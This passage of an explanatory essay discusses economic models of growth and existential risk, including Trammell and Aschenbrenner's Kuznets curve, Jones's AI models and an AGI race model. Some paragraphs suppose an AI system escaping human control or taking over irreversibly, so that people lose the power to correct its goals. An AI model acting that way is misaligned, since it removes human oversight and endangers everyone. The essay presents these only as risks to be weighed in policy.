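The protections could be treaties or habits of caution that take time to develop regardless of what happens in laboratories. Cumulative risk equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1 and is infinite if k is 1 or more. The units of time are arbitrary.

| k | Hazard rate at t = 99 | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
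| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | infinite | 0 |

The protections improve fast enough to outpace the dangers when k is 0.5, but with k at 1.5 the hazard rate, though it still falls forever, falls too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. Stagnation was fatal in the earlier models, but here it is the safest option because the protections keep improving while technology stands still.

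"Existential Risk and Growth" replies that policy responds to technology, so protections do not follow a fixed schedule. Suppose the example also includes extra protection from growth that divides the hazard rate by A^b. If b is 0.5, raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 lowers the chance of survival from 26% to 2%. If b is 2, the same acceleration raises it from 51% to 67%. If b is exactly 1, acceleration does not change the chance of survival. In this example, acceleration therefore raises the chance of survival only if the protection that growth brings, not counting protection that would have come with time anyway, more than offsets the danger that growth brings.

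In the revised model, optimal policy satisfies this condition once the planner starts making sacrifices. Before then, acceleration helps only by bringing forward the safer period that follows. If that period depends on slow changes in institutions, faster technology may not bring it forward.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim to faster movement along the path that technology would have taken anyway. The claim does not cover a subsidy for a dangerous technology that nobody would otherwise have invented, or a policy that speeds up dangerous inventions but not protective ones. They acknowledge that promoting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than any general change in the speed of technological development.

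Even a balanced boost to technology can increase existential risk if it comes at the wrong time. Suppose technology will hardly advance for a century and will then grow exponentially, and the planner will begin to make sacrifices soon after growth starts. A sudden jump in technology at the outset raises the hazard rate throughout the slow century and saves only a little time once growth starts. This does not contradict the theorem about acceleration, because the jump does not let society skip the stagnant period. But many real policies, such as a single large transfer of technology between countries, may resemble the jump more than an acceleration.

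### How much weight the models can bear

Early opinions of the draft were divided. One participant in the online discussion, who agreed with Shulman, welcomed the attempt at a simple model but thought it should hardly influence anyone's beliefs. Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, later summarised formal reviews of the paper for the Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research. RePEc, an index of economics papers, lists separate evaluations by Seth Benzell and Ioannis Bournakis, and a response from Aschenbrenner and Trammell. The summary is dated 18 July 2024, so the reviewers judged a version earlier than the December 2024 one.

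The safest conclusion from the models is that richer people should be willing to give up more for survival. It follows from a γ above 1, for which there is independent evidence, and does not depend on the exact formula for the hazard rate. The models also show, without relying on many predictions about particular technologies, that ordinary economic behaviour could produce a time of perils. This partly answers the complaint that believers in a time of perils had offered little argument for it.

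The conclusions about whether humanity is doomed are much more fragile, because the hazard formulas hold the effects of danger (ε) and safety (β) constant forever. If safety measures are weak today but become powerful later, an economist who measured ε and β perfectly today might wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain. The economist could make the opposite mistake if new dangers prove harder to control than old ones. Society might also learn to produce the same comforts in less dangerous ways, which would in effect lower ε.

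One argument for faster growth can be made without a formula. It assumes that growth will continue in any case, and that it either always lowers the hazard rate or always raises it, but nobody knows which. If growth always lowers the rate, faster growth brings safety sooner. If growth always raises it, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so faster growth does not reduce the chance of permanent survival. Someone who cares only about that chance should therefore favour faster growth. The Kuznets curve violates the premise, because the hazard rate rises and then falls. The premise also fails in any world where slower growth would give protections time to catch up.

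The argument also treats all doomed worlds as equally bad. Todd pointed out to Aschenbrenner that a civilisation certain to end might still last for tens of millions of years, and that extending its life could be very valuable. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds in which humanity survives for a very long time matter far more, though he wanted to think further about cases in which catastrophe is inevitable but distant. This affects what to do now, because if faster growth would bring forward an unavoidable catastrophe, it would prevent many generations from ever living, even though the probability of permanent survival stayed at zero.

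## What the argument implies for the speed of AI development

Advocates of faster AI development took up the revised paper within weeks. James Pethokoukis discussed the December 2024 version in January 2025, in "AI acceleration," a post in his newsletter *Faster, Please!* He compares technological progress to a ladder with some dangerous rungs, where climbing slowly means spending longer on them. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, he argues, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the time society is exposed to AI's risks. Richer societies can also afford more protection. He concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." 2PM drew a similar lesson from the December 2025 version and told business executives to show caution by guiding AI rather than slowing it down.

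The ladder illustrates state risk well but not transition risk, which comes from taking the steps themselves. If each of ten steps carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take five years or twenty. 2PM also claims that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but the passage it quotes from the paper doesn't support a claim that strong. If the safest growth rate is above zero, permanent stagnation is not the safest option, but the actual rate could still be too fast.

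### What the paper says about regulating AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their conclusion in two ways. Their result concerns faster movement along the whole path of technology, and AI is only one technology among many. They also state that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth in their model lowers risk largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

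"Existential Risk and Growth" cites the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) as a reaction to calls for heavy AI regulation. Andreessen could be read as holding that society should never give up much consumption for safety, and the paper says its argument does not support that view. It does call for today's safety measures to be well targeted and to do little to slow broad technological progress.

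Whether the paper's argument counts against an AI policy depends on what the policy restricts. In the model, a ban on using a dangerous AI system gives up consumption for safety, which a rich society should be willing to do. A halt to all research would slow technology itself, which is usually a mistake in the model. A pause in training the most advanced AI systems falls between these cases because it stops only one line of research, and the theorem about acceleration does not settle whether it is justified.

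Pethokoukis accepts part of this. He contrasts a broad slowdown with targeted regulation and lists proposals from Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, including tighter security at AI companies and an international regime against the spread of the technology. By his account, Aschenbrenner also warns there that an international race while AI abilities rise rapidly would create extreme risks.

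### The case for slowing down

Much of the danger from AI may be transition risk. A system that escapes human control could cause a catastrophe soon after its developers first run it, even if society would otherwise have moved quickly to more advanced technology. A permanent halt would avoid that danger, but a temporary pause would merely postpone it if developers later ran the same experiments with the same precautions. The value of a pause therefore depends on how people use the time.

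In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, Issa Rice raised two reasons to expect extra time to help. Wei Dai had argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower growth gives safety research a chance to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that more people and more computing power speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI. If either is right, general growth favours unsafe AI, much as in the example where protections improve on a fixed schedule. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that, if transformative AI could come soon, several years of favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

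Another participant replied that safety depends on the resources people devote to it, and that a poor, reckless society might waste any extra time. This is a fair objection to a general slowdown that leaves everyone poorer. It is a weaker objection to pausing only AI, because the rest of the economy could keep growing and fund safety research.

The timescale is a more awkward problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects forecasts of when AI will outperform humans at all economically valuable work, ranging from 2027 to 2047. In the 2024 simulation, the planner starts to give up consumption only around 2049, and the hazard rate then takes about 170 years to halve. Under the simulation's formulas, a ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years from about 2.6% to 3.1%. The risk accumulated since the leap stays above its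 old path for roughly a century, and humanity is more likely to have survived because of the leap only after that.

The participant who answered Rice conceded that the long-term benefit may never arrive if AI determines humanity's fate within 50 to 100 years, but also pointed out that faster growth would make the curve play out in less time. With the 2024 parameters, growth of 20% a year would make the hazard rate fall by 4% a year in the long run, halving it about every 17 years. AI might produce such growth, but the wealth would have to arrive before the crucial decisions are made.

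Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to doubt that it will. Production is a chain of tasks, and the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest, so large gains must wait until machines can do nearly all of them. But one broken link is enough to cause harm. Someone could use an AI that excels at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had made everyone rich. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's view that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term, even if its abilities continue to improve very rapidly. The danger could therefore arrive before the wealth that, in the Kuznets curve argument, leads people to spend more on safety.

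### What a pause would have to achieve

The main reply to proposals for a pause is that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and an unstable climate would remain dangerous throughout it. AI might also help reduce those dangers. In the December 2025 abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner name faster technological solutions as one of the two ways development can lower risk.

A rough calculation shows how strong this reply is. Suppose the existing hazard rate is 0.1% a year and a ten-year pause in AI delays a safer era by ten years. The pause then adds about one percentage point of risk. If advanced AI would otherwise carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, the pause improves humanity's odds only if it lowers that chance below about 9.1%. If the existing hazard rate is 0.01% a year, close to Trammell's illustrative figure, lowering the chance to 9.9% is enough. If the safer era does not depend on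 AI, the pause does not add this risk.

The case for pausing AI development depends on facts that the Kuznets curve does not show. It is strong if most of the remaining risk comes from AI itself, if researchers can make AI safer without first building more capable systems, and if rival developers would also stop. It is weak if nuclear war or a pandemic is likely during the pause and AI would help prevent it, or if safety researchers need the most advanced systems to learn anything useful.

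A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, another online discussion, objected that speeding up might be unwise if risk is low now and AI will bring a very high peak. For pure state risk, a high peak is not a reason to go slower, because passing quickly over a high peak avoids more risk than passing quickly over a low one. But the commenter also proposed devoting a larger share of resources to safety at the same rate of growth. That would lower the peak, and nothing in the model is a reason to wait for faster growth before doing it.

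### How much risk is growth worth?

Other economists have modelled AI directly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the growth AI could bring. The figures here come from the 2023 version of the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2024.

In the simpler of its two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of ending humanity. At the start, a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, and society should stop running the AI once that ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. With γ at 1, the ratio rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the annual risk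 is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start the AI at all.

In the second model, society makes a single choice about whether to accept AI, which carries a one-time chance that everyone dies. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
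|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, people would take only a small risk even for infinite consumption, because the welfare that consumption can provide is limited. That limit does not apply to the welfare gained from longer lives. People would take a considerable risk to halve mortality, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

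When Jones gives the future much more weight, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does, because every later generation would also live longer. Someone who wants humanity to survive permanently would reject that trade. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

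Unlike Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones assumes that doing without AI is perfectly safe. Jones's model has no nuclear or biological hazard for AI to remove, and no safety spending to make AI less dangerous. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 4.9%. That rises to 9.6% if the world without AI faces an existential hazard of 0.1% a year that successful AI would eliminate, but only to 5.4% if the hazard is 0.01% a year.

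### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much to spend on protection. The baseline in the March 2025 draft is a one-time 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values an American life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them the best policy is to spend nothing.

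These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Ten years of spending at 15.8% of GDP would cost about $134,000 per American, but cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula appears to include the protection from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is included, Jones's baseline risk justifies no spending. Large spending would still be justified if the risk were higher. A 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year, and Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

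The corrected baseline agrees with the 2024 simulation, in which the planner faces a similar risk of about 1% over the next decade and also spends nothing on safety yet. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then follow what happens as people grow richer. Jones considers one decade and one danger, so speed is not a choice, and the right amount of safety spending depends mainly on how large the risk is and how much spending now can reduce it.

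### When safety cannot wait

Growiec and Prettner compare a future in which AI automates the whole economy and serves human interests with others in which AI takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or later. In the good case, output grows at the pace of computing hardware, historically 20% to 30% a year. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for such growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal. If money could not eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. The growth outweighs the danger only if welfare can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

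This differs from the Kuznets curve because an AI takeover is irreversible. People lose the power to interfere with the AI's actions, so they must make sure beforehand that its goals are compatible with human welfare. They cannot use wealth gained after the takeover to correct those goals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, by contrast, can tighten safety policy at any time while humanity survives. Growiec and Prettner's premise is contestable, since companies might hand over authority gradually and take some of it back. But if it holds, the long decline that accounts for most of the risk and most of the benefit in the 2024 simulation does not take place under human control.

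### Why firms may race anyway

Both papers assume a planner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

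When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. They do so because a firm that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 500, and otherwise earns its developer 100. Its expected value to the developer is 80 − 100, or −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it, staying out is worth −100, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth 40 − 100, or −60. The firm therefore joins, although everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI.

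In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether wealth brings safety depends on how many firms are competing to build AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than a critical number, because each can put more into safety, but raises the risk when there are more. The model covers firms rather than whole societies, but it supplies the kind of mechanism that Shulman found missing from the Kuznets curve. It also suggests remedies other than a general slowdown. A firm that credibly commits to caution can induce its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project could do the same.

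### A restricted release in 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to its new models, citing the government's security concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal headline listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #38*. The Trump administration had asked the company to limit its next release, according to an Axios headline in the same list.

This restriction is weak evidence that the turn to safety that the Kuznets curve predicts has begun, because people were hardly any richer than a year earlier. If γ is 1.5 and a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, 2% growth raises that multiple by only about 1.5%. The systems, however, had changed a great deal. A planner in the model buys more safety when danger rises, even if income stays the same, so we can learn little about the effect of wealth from a response to more dangerous systems.

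Nor does limiting access to a few new products reduce the public's consumption much. OpenAI was also under government pressure, and a company may give way simply to avoid a conflict. Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, still favours continued AI progress and had long doubted that governments would do much to delay it, but now thinks a slowdown is possible. He attributes this to fear of self-improving AI, and that fear could grow just as quickly in a society that was not getting richer.
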